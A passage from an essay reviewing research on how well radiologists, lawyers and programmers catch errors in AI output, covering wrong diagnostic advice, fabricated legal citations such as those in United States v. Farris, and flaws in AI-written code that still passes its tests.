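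To reduce the influence of wrong suggestions, the researchers gave some radiologists heat maps and details of the features behind each suggestion, and showed others a video about the limitations of medical AI. Neither helped much. Sánchez describes a trial with a similar result, in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works. A radiologist who knows that an AI makes mistakes cannot tell from that alone which of two neighbouring scores fits the image.

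Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested three Swedish breast radiologists, each with more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. As in Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either saw something suspicious.

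With the AI, the radiologists found 75% of the cancers, down from 81% without it. They missed 39 cancers that they had found on their own, and found 16 that they had missed. But they also correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, so their overall ability to separate cancer from healthy tissue improved. The AI alone found 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists' results moved towards both figures. The researchers used a flagging threshold from an earlier study, which gave the AI the same specificity as the average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Half the women in this group had cancer, so that threshold made the AI too cautious about flagging cancer, and the radiologists partly adopted its caution.

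The two readers were most likely to abandon a positive reading when they had seen few signs of cancer. One abandoned 25% of her positive readings when she had seen a single sign, but only 6% when she had seen three or more. The other reader's figures were 24% and 2%. So it helps to have several independent findings that support a diagnosis, which fits the account of checking as a search for evidence. The readers also differed in how often they changed a positive reading to a negative one (21% and 41% of the time), but the paper is inconsistent about which reader was more experienced, so we can't tell from this difference whether experience helps.

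Research on older computer aids for mammography raises the possibility that these aids harm skilled readers more than weaker ones. In one study that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe, an aid helped radiologists find easy cancers but made them worse at finding difficult ones, and the most skilled readers were the ones who lost sensitivity. This makes sense if only they could find the difficult cancers unaided. When the aid fails to mark a faint tumour, an expert may take the missing mark as a reason to move on, whereas a weaker reader would have missed the tumour anyway. Studies that measure only the average reader, or only false alarms, can miss this harm.

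Experience sometimes makes no measurable difference. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions first with only an AI's predictions and then with explanations as well. The explanations improved average accuracy by a few percentage points, but among 61 dermatologists, the size of the improvement had almost no correlation (−0.08) with self-reported experience in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. This is consistent with the studies of wrong advice, because everyone in the experiment was a specialist and benefiting from an explanation is a different skill from noticing that a diagnosis is wrong.

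### Giving experts their results

In most of these studies, doctors had expertise but no outcome feedback. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen et al., 2025) comes closest to testing the two together. A small group of radiologists examined MRI scans for prostate cancer, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. After a break, the researchers showed them how accurate they had been alone, how accurate the AI had been, and how accurate they had been with its help. The radiologists then diagnosed scans again, seeing the AI's prediction from the start.

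The radiologists followed the AI more often in the second round, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In both rounds, they did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they overrode too many of its correct predictions. Other radiologists also give AI too little weight.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the researchers introduced it at the same time as they began showing the prediction first. Either change could have made the radiologists follow the AI more. The feedback also gave only totals, and a radiologist can't learn from a track record which scans she misread or what she should have noticed on them. The nurses who learned to recognise infections in newborn babies did so from individual cases whose outcomes they knew. Radiologists might still check AI better if they could review each scan alongside its biopsy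 result.

### From simulated errors to real screening

Reader studies show how doctors respond to wrong AI advice, but most include far more wrong advice than a good AI would give. The best evidence on real use comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist instead of two read most of them. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and Sánchez reviews them together with the trial's earlier analyses.

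| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the extra detection did not lead to other cancers being missed. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Trials of AI in colonoscopy have also found higher detection rates, although doctors who use the AI may become less skilled at working without it.

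These results are compatible with the reader studies. Suppose radiologists were as accurate as those Dratsch and colleagues tested. If the AI were wrong about 30% of mammograms, very experienced radiologists would be right 71% of the time and inexperienced ones 62%. If it were wrong about 5%, the figures would be 80% and 77%. The radiologist's experience therefore affects average accuracy less when the AI is more accurate. But patients whose mammograms the AI gets wrong still depend on the radiologist to catch the error, and she may be less alert if errors are rare.

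The trial compared two ways of organising screening and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. The AI group could have done better because the radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes, because the AI pointed out cancers they would have missed, or both. Which explanation is right may not matter to a health service choosing between the two systems, but it matters to a radiologist who wants to know how much her own checks help.

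The trial supplied outcome feedback that a radiologist would seldom get on her own. A cancer found between screenings may be one that the radiologist or the AI missed. At a rate of 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms could expect about eight, and some could take up to two years to appear.

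## Checking legal research written by AI

A lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case in an AI's answer exists, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer. Legal arguments rest on authority, meaning the statutes and earlier court decisions that a judge must follow or may find persuasive. Lawyers cite each one precisely enough for a reader to look it up, so checking ought to replace outcome feedback more easily in law than in medicine. Yet courts keep finding two kinds of error in papers written with AI: fabricated authority, where the cited source does not exist, and misstated authority, where the writer describes a real source incorrectly.

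### Six questions to ask about a citation

A reader can check a citation by asking six questions, which run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Question | How to answer it | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the citation and compare the name | Database access |
| Is the quotation in it? | Search the text for the quoted words | Database access |
| Does it support the claim? | Read what the court decided and why | Legal training, unless the mismatch is obvious |
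| Is it still good law? | Look for later decisions or statutes that changed it | Usually a paid database, and training to judge the effect of what turns up |
| Does it bind this court? | Compare the court that decided it with the one hearing the case | Basic legal training |
| What is missing? | Research the question again | Database access and legal training |

A citation can pair the wrong case name with numbers that lead to a real case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The numbers refer to page 348 of volume 995 in a series of US court reports, but the case there is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. A reader who checks only that the numbers lead to a case will miss the error.

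A reader who can't find a case may also wrongly conclude that it is fake. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers, using CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. CourtListener's lookup returned nothing for 129 correct citations. One AI model flagged 66% of these as false, while GPT-5 searched elsewhere and flagged 24%. A person without a subscription to a commercial database could easily make the same mistake. This is less of a problem in Canada, where one free service has nearly all court judgments since 2001.

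A source can pass the first three tests and still be out of date. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI systems on Indian contract law, which changed in 2018. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ruled that the change did not apply to older contracts, but in late 2024 it recalled that judgment. Meta AI still treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. Anyone who looked up the 2022 judgment would have found a real case on exactly that point. All three systems did worse on ten questions about the amended law than on 50 about other contract law: ChatGPT fell from 92% to 70%, Perplexity from 80% to 60%, and Meta AI from 72% to 50%. Ten questions is a small sample, and they may have been harder for other reasons, but a drop of about 20 points in all three systems is a good reason to check dates.

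Omissions are the hardest errors to find, as they were for the scientist who asked an AI about microphone tests. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a legal draft doesn't show which decisions it has left out, so the only way to find them is to redo the research. Williams also cites a New York judge who said a major problem with AI-written filings is that they often ignore decisions of the state appeals court that the judge has to follow. A reader can notice this only if she knows which court that is.

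### The briefs in United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes a filing in enough detail to work through the six questions. The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The lawyer then worked on the AI's draft for six hours and filed it.

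The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations they could not trace, one attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two to earlier decisions, Washington and Anthony.

| Question | Answer for the Farris briefs |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, all three do |
| Is the quotation in it? | No, all three quotations were invented |
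| Does it support the claim? | No, the briefs misstated both decisions |
| Is it still good law? | The judges raised no doubt about this |
| Does it bind this court? | Both decisions came from the Sixth Circuit itself |
| What is missing? | Unknown; a new lawyer had to write new briefs |

A check that stopped at the first question would have passed everything. The second question, which takes no legal training to answer, was enough to expose all three citations. The judges also looked for similar wording in other sources, in case the lawyer had only mixed up his references, but found none.

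A layperson would have found one of the two misstated decisions easier to catch than the other. The main brief said that the Washington decision reversed a sentencing increase, but it upheld one. A patient reader could probably discover that without legal training. The error about Anthony is harder to catch. The brief said that the court had thrown out an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone. The court had thrown out an increase, so a reader who checked only the result would have found no error. But the court's reason was a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had admitted to being a director and supervisor. To see that Anthony did not help Farris, a reader has to know that a decision supports only the point on which it was decided.

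Some misstatements are much cruder. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that lawyers in an earlier Sixth Circuit case attributed a supposed quotation about frivolous claims to a decision about which city's rates should determine lawyers' fees. Anyone who opened that decision could have seen that it was about a different subject.

The court in Washington upheld the increase, so a decision that seemed to help Farris is one that his lawyer may have to distinguish from his case. A beginner who learned this might only delete the quotation, whereas an expert would see that the brief needs a new argument.

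The Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer, refused to pay him for the appeal, and referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who was not at fault, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

### How often AI gets authority wrong

The best-known error rates for commercial legal AI tools come from Magesh and colleagues (2025), who tested products from LexisNexis and Westlaw's owner in 2024. Williams gives the share of incorrect or unsupported answers as 17–33%, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model of the time. The tools have changed since, so these figures shouldn't guide how much anyone trusts them today. But the tests showed that an AI connected to a legal database can still misstate what it finds there, as happened in Farris.

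Liu and colleagues measured fabrication over a longer period. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number. The last column of the table uses their rates to show the chance that a document with 20 citations contains at least one fabricated case, assuming that the errors are independent.

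| Model | Fabricated citations | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% | 74% |

Errors probably cluster in practice, so fewer documents would be affected, with more errors in each. The rates also exclude misstated authority. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. The rise after 2024 shows that a newer model isn't necessarily safer in this respect, but eight models from one company are weak evidence for a forecast, and GPT-5.1 is now more than a year old.

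The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. An experienced lawyer may notice from memory that something is wrong with a citation to a landmark case, but few lawyers remember much about obscure ones. As AI cites less familiar cases, a lawyer's memory becomes less useful for spotting fakes, and looking up each case becomes more important.

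AI can help look up citations. Liu and colleagues seeded errors into excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 search for them. It caught 83% of the errors, including 83% of altered quotations and 84% of misstatements of a court's holding (what it decided). It caught only 18% of wrong page numbers, because for many cases only paid databases show the page breaks. Fewer than half of its flags were right. Half of the test excerpts contained an error, and errors are less common in ordinary briefs, so the proportion of correct flags would be lower there. A lawyer can dismiss most false flags by opening the case, so this is a useful first pass for someone with access to the cases. The system also found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in briefs from before 2022.

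### What a list of caught cases can show

The most widely used count of such filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin. The American Bar Association's journal profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database listed 1,522 cases in April 2026, and Williams gives a count of more than 2,293 from later in the year. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 cases by late October, including some that were only suspected.

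People without lawyers account for most of these cases. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis, Pfefferkorn reports that Charlotin's US entries in October 2025 included 160 involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. Cheong and colleagues report a similar split from a tracker with 1,345 incidents in April 2026: 803 self-represented litigants (60%), 509 lawyers (38%) and 16 judges.

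It is tempting to read the split as evidence that lawyers check better, but it can't show that. The number of cases on such a list is the product of three quantities:

cases listed = AI-assisted filings × share with bad authority × share of those that a court notices and discusses

Self-represented litigants may appear on the list more often than lawyers because they use AI more, because they use cheaper tools, or because they face professional opponents who look up every citation. Nobody knows how the two groups compare on any of these. The list's growth is also hard to interpret, because AI use seems to have grown too. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as AI-written in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The list could therefore have grown quickly even if people had become more careful.

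Apart from some cases of alleged AI use, Charlotin includes a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so errors that nobody notices don't appear. Opponents catch many errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change in military health coverage pointed out invented quotations and misstated holdings in a government lawyer's brief, and the judge confirmed them. But many cases have no active opponent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6% of defendants respond in debt-collection cases in Los Angeles.

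The list probably also undercounts misstated authority, which is harder to catch than a case that doesn't exist. Of 50 consecutive entries from 31 March to 8 April 2026, 42 include something labelled as fabricated, and only seven consist entirely of false quotations or misrepresented material. The entry for Farris lists fabrication and false quotations but omits the two misstated holdings, though the judges described them at length.

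Pfefferkorn looked more closely at the 114 lawyer cases. Of the 34 that identified the AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but some involved specialist products from Westlaw or LexisNexis. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. To explain this, Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices have heavy workloads and little support. That is plausible, but small practices also dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers. Large firms may also have someone who catches the errors before filing.

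### Why lawyers skip an easy check

Farris's lawyer had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. He used a Westlaw product, from a company whose main business is supplying the text of court decisions. Six hours would have been ample time to search three sources for three quotations, but he admitted that he had not properly verified the draft. His failure is therefore poor evidence about whether lawyers can recognise misstated authority, because he never compared the draft with the sources.

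Other cases follow the same pattern. In one, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, failed to verify it, and not been forthcoming about it afterwards. These lawyers may have caught a high share of the errors in the citations they examined and none in the ones they didn't, so their overall catch rate would be a poor measure of their skill.

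Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. Williams blames the lack of evidence about error rates, since the policy did not specify how much checking this tool and this task required. That is a good explanation for errors of reasoning, where a lawyer can't recheck everything and has to choose what to check, but a weaker one for invented cases. A lawyer can look up every case she cites without knowing the AI's error rate, and Williams agrees that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools.

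Time is a better explanation for skipping that check. Williams mentions a "verification-value paradox", in which checking an AI's work uses up most of the time the AI saved. The problem is worst for a lawyer who took on more work because drafting had become faster. Trust in the supplier may matter too. The Sixth Circuit warned that lawyers must still check the output when the tool comes from a trusted legal company, and Farris's lawyer said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. A case name followed by a volume and page number used to be good evidence that someone had looked up the case, and lawyers have spent their careers reading such citations without reason to doubt that the case exists.

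Evidence from Los Angeles suggests that having enough time matters when checking legal filings. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt claim, the court can issue a default judgment, and the creditor wins without a trial. The court's research attorneys have to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend an average of four minutes on it. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests and found six with defects that should have led to rejection, but the court had rejected none of the six. The researchers then gave law students 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Working without AI, the students rejected 8 of 11 defective cases. The two sets of cases differed, and the checklist probably helped as well as the extra time. Even so, newcomers with more time and a checklist seem to have caught the kinds of defects that experienced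 staff let through.

Checking whether a case exists takes no legal training, but some people lack the means to do it. US courts have noted that many self-represented litigants don't know that AI can invent cases. Those who do know may be unable to look cases up, since commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, according to Liu and colleagues. Cost affects some lawyers too. One of the 17 public-defence professionals whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database from the state bar.

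### How students and laypeople judge legal text

In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) argued that less competent users will detect fewer of an AI's fabrications. The argument is plausible, but Mik offered no data for it, and later studies test only parts of it.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK participants 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, with advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. When they didn't know the source, they rated the AI's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, and a second group gave 7.08 and 6.82. The difference nearly vanished in another group that was told the source. The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', so people's usual preference for longer answers can't explain the result. They were also harder to read, which participants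 may have taken as a sign of quality. In a third experiment, participants could tell the AI's advice from the lawyers' only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is chance).

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was right, so preferring the AI's advice was not necessarily a mistake. One example shows what a legal check could have added. A man had received a ticket, supposedly under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI repeated that name and described the section as a ban on obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, where section 5 covers breaking traffic orders for a particular road. Both answers cited a section number, so its presence would not have helped a layperson choose between them.

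John and colleagues asked 380 law students in India how often they checked AI citations against a reliable source. Those who had come across fake citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking, while those who had never seen one scored 2.8. The researchers suggest that students start checking after an AI has misled them, which would be a form of outcome feedback. But checking could also be why some students had seen more fakes, because a student who never checks will seldom discover that a citation is fake. The survey can't separate these explanations because it was taken at one time, and it relied on students' descriptions of their own habits. Although 82% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, 53% said they checked only sometimes, so knowing the penalty was evidently not enough to make checking routine.

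In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students reviewed debt cases, and half of them also saw an AI's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations linked to the pages they came from. The software checked that each quotation appeared in the file before showing it, which settled the first two of the six questions. Students with the AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement.

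The students also became better at separating sound cases from defective ones. For defects that a creditor could fix by amending the claim, students without AI rejected 86% of the defective cases and 31% of the sound ones, a discrimination of 0.55. With AI they rejected 89% and 18%, raising it to 0.71. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer sound cases. The students accepted some of the AI's mistakes that people working alone would have avoided, but they caught most of them. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

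This task was easier than checking legal research because everything the students needed was in a file of about 55 pages, and they already had the list of requirements. They didn't have to check whether an old decision still applied or whether the AI had overlooked a better one. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues describe, also suggests that directing readers to the source helps. Among 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

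None of these studies compares how well lawyers and laypeople catch misstated authority, and Williams knows of no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI legal writing. Researchers could compare the two groups by giving both the excerpts that Liu and colleagues seeded with errors, and recording catch rates and false-alarm rates separately for invented cases, altered quotations and misstated holdings. If the six questions above are marked correctly, the two groups should do about equally well on invented cases and differ most on decisions like Anthony, where the result is right and the reason is wrong. Both groups would need the same database and the same amount of time. Otherwise, the lawyers might do better only because they could open the cases.

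## Checking code written by AI

A programmer can run an AI's code and often see within seconds whether it works. She can also write tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Both give her outcome feedback much sooner than a radiologist or a lawyer would get it. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and some faults cause no visible trouble in ordinary use.

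| Fault | When the programmer finds out |
|---|---|
| A misspelled function name | As soon as the code runs |
| A wrong total when a customer returns an item | When a test includes a return, or a customer complains |
| Files that get mixed up when two people upload at once | When the site gets busy |
| A way for any user to edit another user's profile | After an attack, or never |
| The same rule copied into six places | Months later, when someone updates only five |

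Expertise adds little when the fault is a misspelled name, because the program crashes and anyone can see that something is wrong. It matters much more for a security hole, because a programmer who misses one may never find out. After watching hundreds of the AI's programs run, she knows how often its code runs correctly, but she may mistake this for evidence that the code is also secure.

### A function that passes its test

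Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched professional developers do short programming tasks with an AI. One task was to write the part of a website that lets people update their profiles. In one session the AI's code had a serious flaw, which this simplified version reproduces:

```python
def update_profile(request):
    user = find_user(request.data["user_id"])
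    user.display_name = request.data["display_name"]
    user.bio = request.data["bio"]
    save(user)
```

The browser sends a user number, a new name and a new biography. The function finds the user with that number and saves the new name and biography. If a tester logs in as Ana, who is user 17, and sends the number 17 with a new biography, Ana's biography changes, so the code passes this obvious test.

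It is still wrong, because it never checks who sent the request. Ana can log in, send the number 42 instead of 17, and rewrite a stranger's profile. The website's own page always sends the right number, so ordinary users won't notice anything, but an attacker can easily send a different one. The remedy is to take the number from the login session, which the server controls:

```python
    user = find_user(request.session["user_id"])
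```

A test could have caught the flaw by logging in as Ana, sending the number 42, and checking that user 42's profile stayed the same. But anyone who thinks of that test already knows enough to find the flaw by reading the code.

An experienced reviewer asks where each value comes from, whether the sender could have changed it, and who should be allowed to make the change. She also mentally tests the code with awkward inputs, such as an ID number that belongs to no user, or a biography containing code that other visitors' browsers would run. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed method for inspecting AI-written code, also checks for quiet failures. For example, the code may catch an error while saving and carry on, so the user sees a success message although nothing was saved. The paper argues that AI produces such code more often than people do, which would make looking for crashes less useful.

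### How much a passed test shows

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying an expert. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes, nearly all of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

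The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Others were rejected for untidy code, and the AI had no chance to revise its work as a person would, so the estimate is not an error rate.

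Tests can also reject good code, since, as OpenAI points out, a test written for one particular change may fail a different but correct solution. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so these tests rarely rejected correct code but passed a lot of code that an expert would reject.

### Do experienced developers catch more?

Early studies suggested that programmers were bad at noticing hidden faults in AI code. Bappy and colleagues recount that Perry and colleagues (2023) found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. Kabir and colleagues (2024) found that programmers often missed errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Mahmoud's *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) summarises work by Prather and colleagues (2024), who described a widening gap between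 stronger student programmers, who could ignore the AI's poor suggestions, and struggling ones, who could be led further astray and still think they understood. The models in these studies are long out of date, but faults that cause no visible trouble are just as hard to see in code from a better model.

Few studies directly compare how many AI errors senior and junior developers catch. In a study that comes close, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although they had just discussed security, none of the 14 mentioned it in their first instructions to the AI, by the paper's main count. Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One immediately saw that the profile code let anyone edit any account. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it identified one that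 the developer hadn't considered.

These two developers had two and three years' experience, and the researchers conclude that experience did not reliably predict who would catch a flaw. The evidence for this is weak, because two catches are too few to compare groups, nobody in the study had worked for more than five years, and participants chose different tasks with different flaws. The study is better evidence that knowing about security doesn't ensure that a developer will think about it while using an AI, much as the NASA scientists could have checked their citations but mostly didn't.

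A much larger experiment shows that experienced reviewers still respond to surface cues. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four seeded errors. Randomly assigned labels described the code's author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not.

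The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings. This may be because almost all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, or because some did not notice the label. However, engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was labelled as the work of a senior author. This effect was small, about 0.15 on a standardised scale, and did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers. The researchers measured ratings and the number of comments, which don't show how many of the seeded errors each reviewer found. Some reviewers left no comments even on faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

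### Knowing that something is wrong

Beginners seem to be about as aware as professionals that AI code can be faulty. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing what they want to an AI. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. All three groups rated the code's quality similarly and gave similar warnings that it can look right but behave wrongly.

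About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were untrained. Untrained users were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the fault. People may exaggerate how carefully they check, especially if checking is part of their job, so the 45% is probably too high.

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes doesn't make up for a lack of skill in checking its work. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales staff read plain-language explanations of how an AI had analysed some marketing data. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some. They still missed serious flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise. They knew about marketing, but they struggled with the separate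 skill of following the steps of an analysis and thinking of alternatives.

Even clear feedback may not help someone who can't interpret it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into an AI without working out what any of them meant. Each message was accurate outcome feedback, but it showed only that the code had failed, and finding the cause took knowledge the user lacked.

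Beginners do better when the fault is small and a test points to it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory course who used GPT-4o-mini to write short programs. Whenever the AI's program was correct, the software tried to replace it with one containing a deliberate error, such as a sorting loop that started in the wrong place. The students then saw a failed test. They edited the code directly more often, and succeeded on the next attempt more often, than when the failure came from their own instructions. This is good evidence that beginners can repair small faults, but not that they can detect them, because the failed test had already shown them that the program was wrong.

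When no test fails, people have to decide what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a person supervised a coding agent, an AI that carries out programming tasks with little guidance, and the agent's work had a defect that produced no error message. In 23 of them, the person made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to examine. Someone who suspects a particular fault can choose an input that would expose it, and domain knowledge should help most with this kind of check.

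### Who gets more done with AI

If experienced programmers are better at rejecting bad code, they should gain more from using AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Who is using AI to code?*. They trained software to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code contributions by 160,097 developers. To create AI-written examples for training, according to an earlier version of the paper, they had one AI describe human-written functions in English and a second AI write new functions from the descriptions. They then compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use.

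AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised output by an estimated 3.6%. Output here means the number of contributions, regardless of the code's quality. Experienced developers became more productive by this measure and moved more readily into new kinds of software, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. Experienced developers may have gained because they checked the code better, or because they had a clearer idea of what to ask for.

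A small experiment on fixing bugs provides partly contrary evidence. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved more problems with AI, while programmers with more general experience did somewhat better without it. Yet those who knew the programming language well seemed to benefit most from the AI, perhaps because they could quickly spot its bad suggestions. The researchers warn that their results are too coarse for firm conclusions, but the pattern would make sense if checking depends more on specific knowledge than on general experience.

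### When AI writes most of the code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day rereading her code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours to reread 45 times as much at the same speed. Google DeepMind, where AI also wrote most of the production code, reported in the same month that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, a person can steer a change without catching its errors.

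The volume is also growing outside these companies' private code. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at 7,524 changes to Codex, an OpenAI coding tool whose code is public. By three AI models' estimates, a single contributor's changes on a small but growing share of days would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

Reviewers appear to approve agents' work more readily as they see more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to open-source projects, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the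 reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because people who approved more also commented less. That argument is weak, since a reviewer has less to comment on when the code is good. The agents received updates during the study, and their code may have improved. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to the changes that caused them and found that agents' changes generally led to bugs about as often as people's did. The agents' rate also fell significantly during part of the study period, which could reflect better code or better reviewing. Seeding errors in agents' changes would help to distinguish habit from justified trust. If approvals rise while reviewers still catch the same share of seeded errors, the reviewers have probably learned something true about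 the agent.

AI can also do some of the code review. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced them. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the change was merged, so it can add to human review.

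The benchmark measures how many known bugs the AI reviewers catch, but not how many of their other comments are wrong. It also can't include bugs that nobody has noticed. The AI reviewers did considerably worse on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time.

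### Writing down what the code should do

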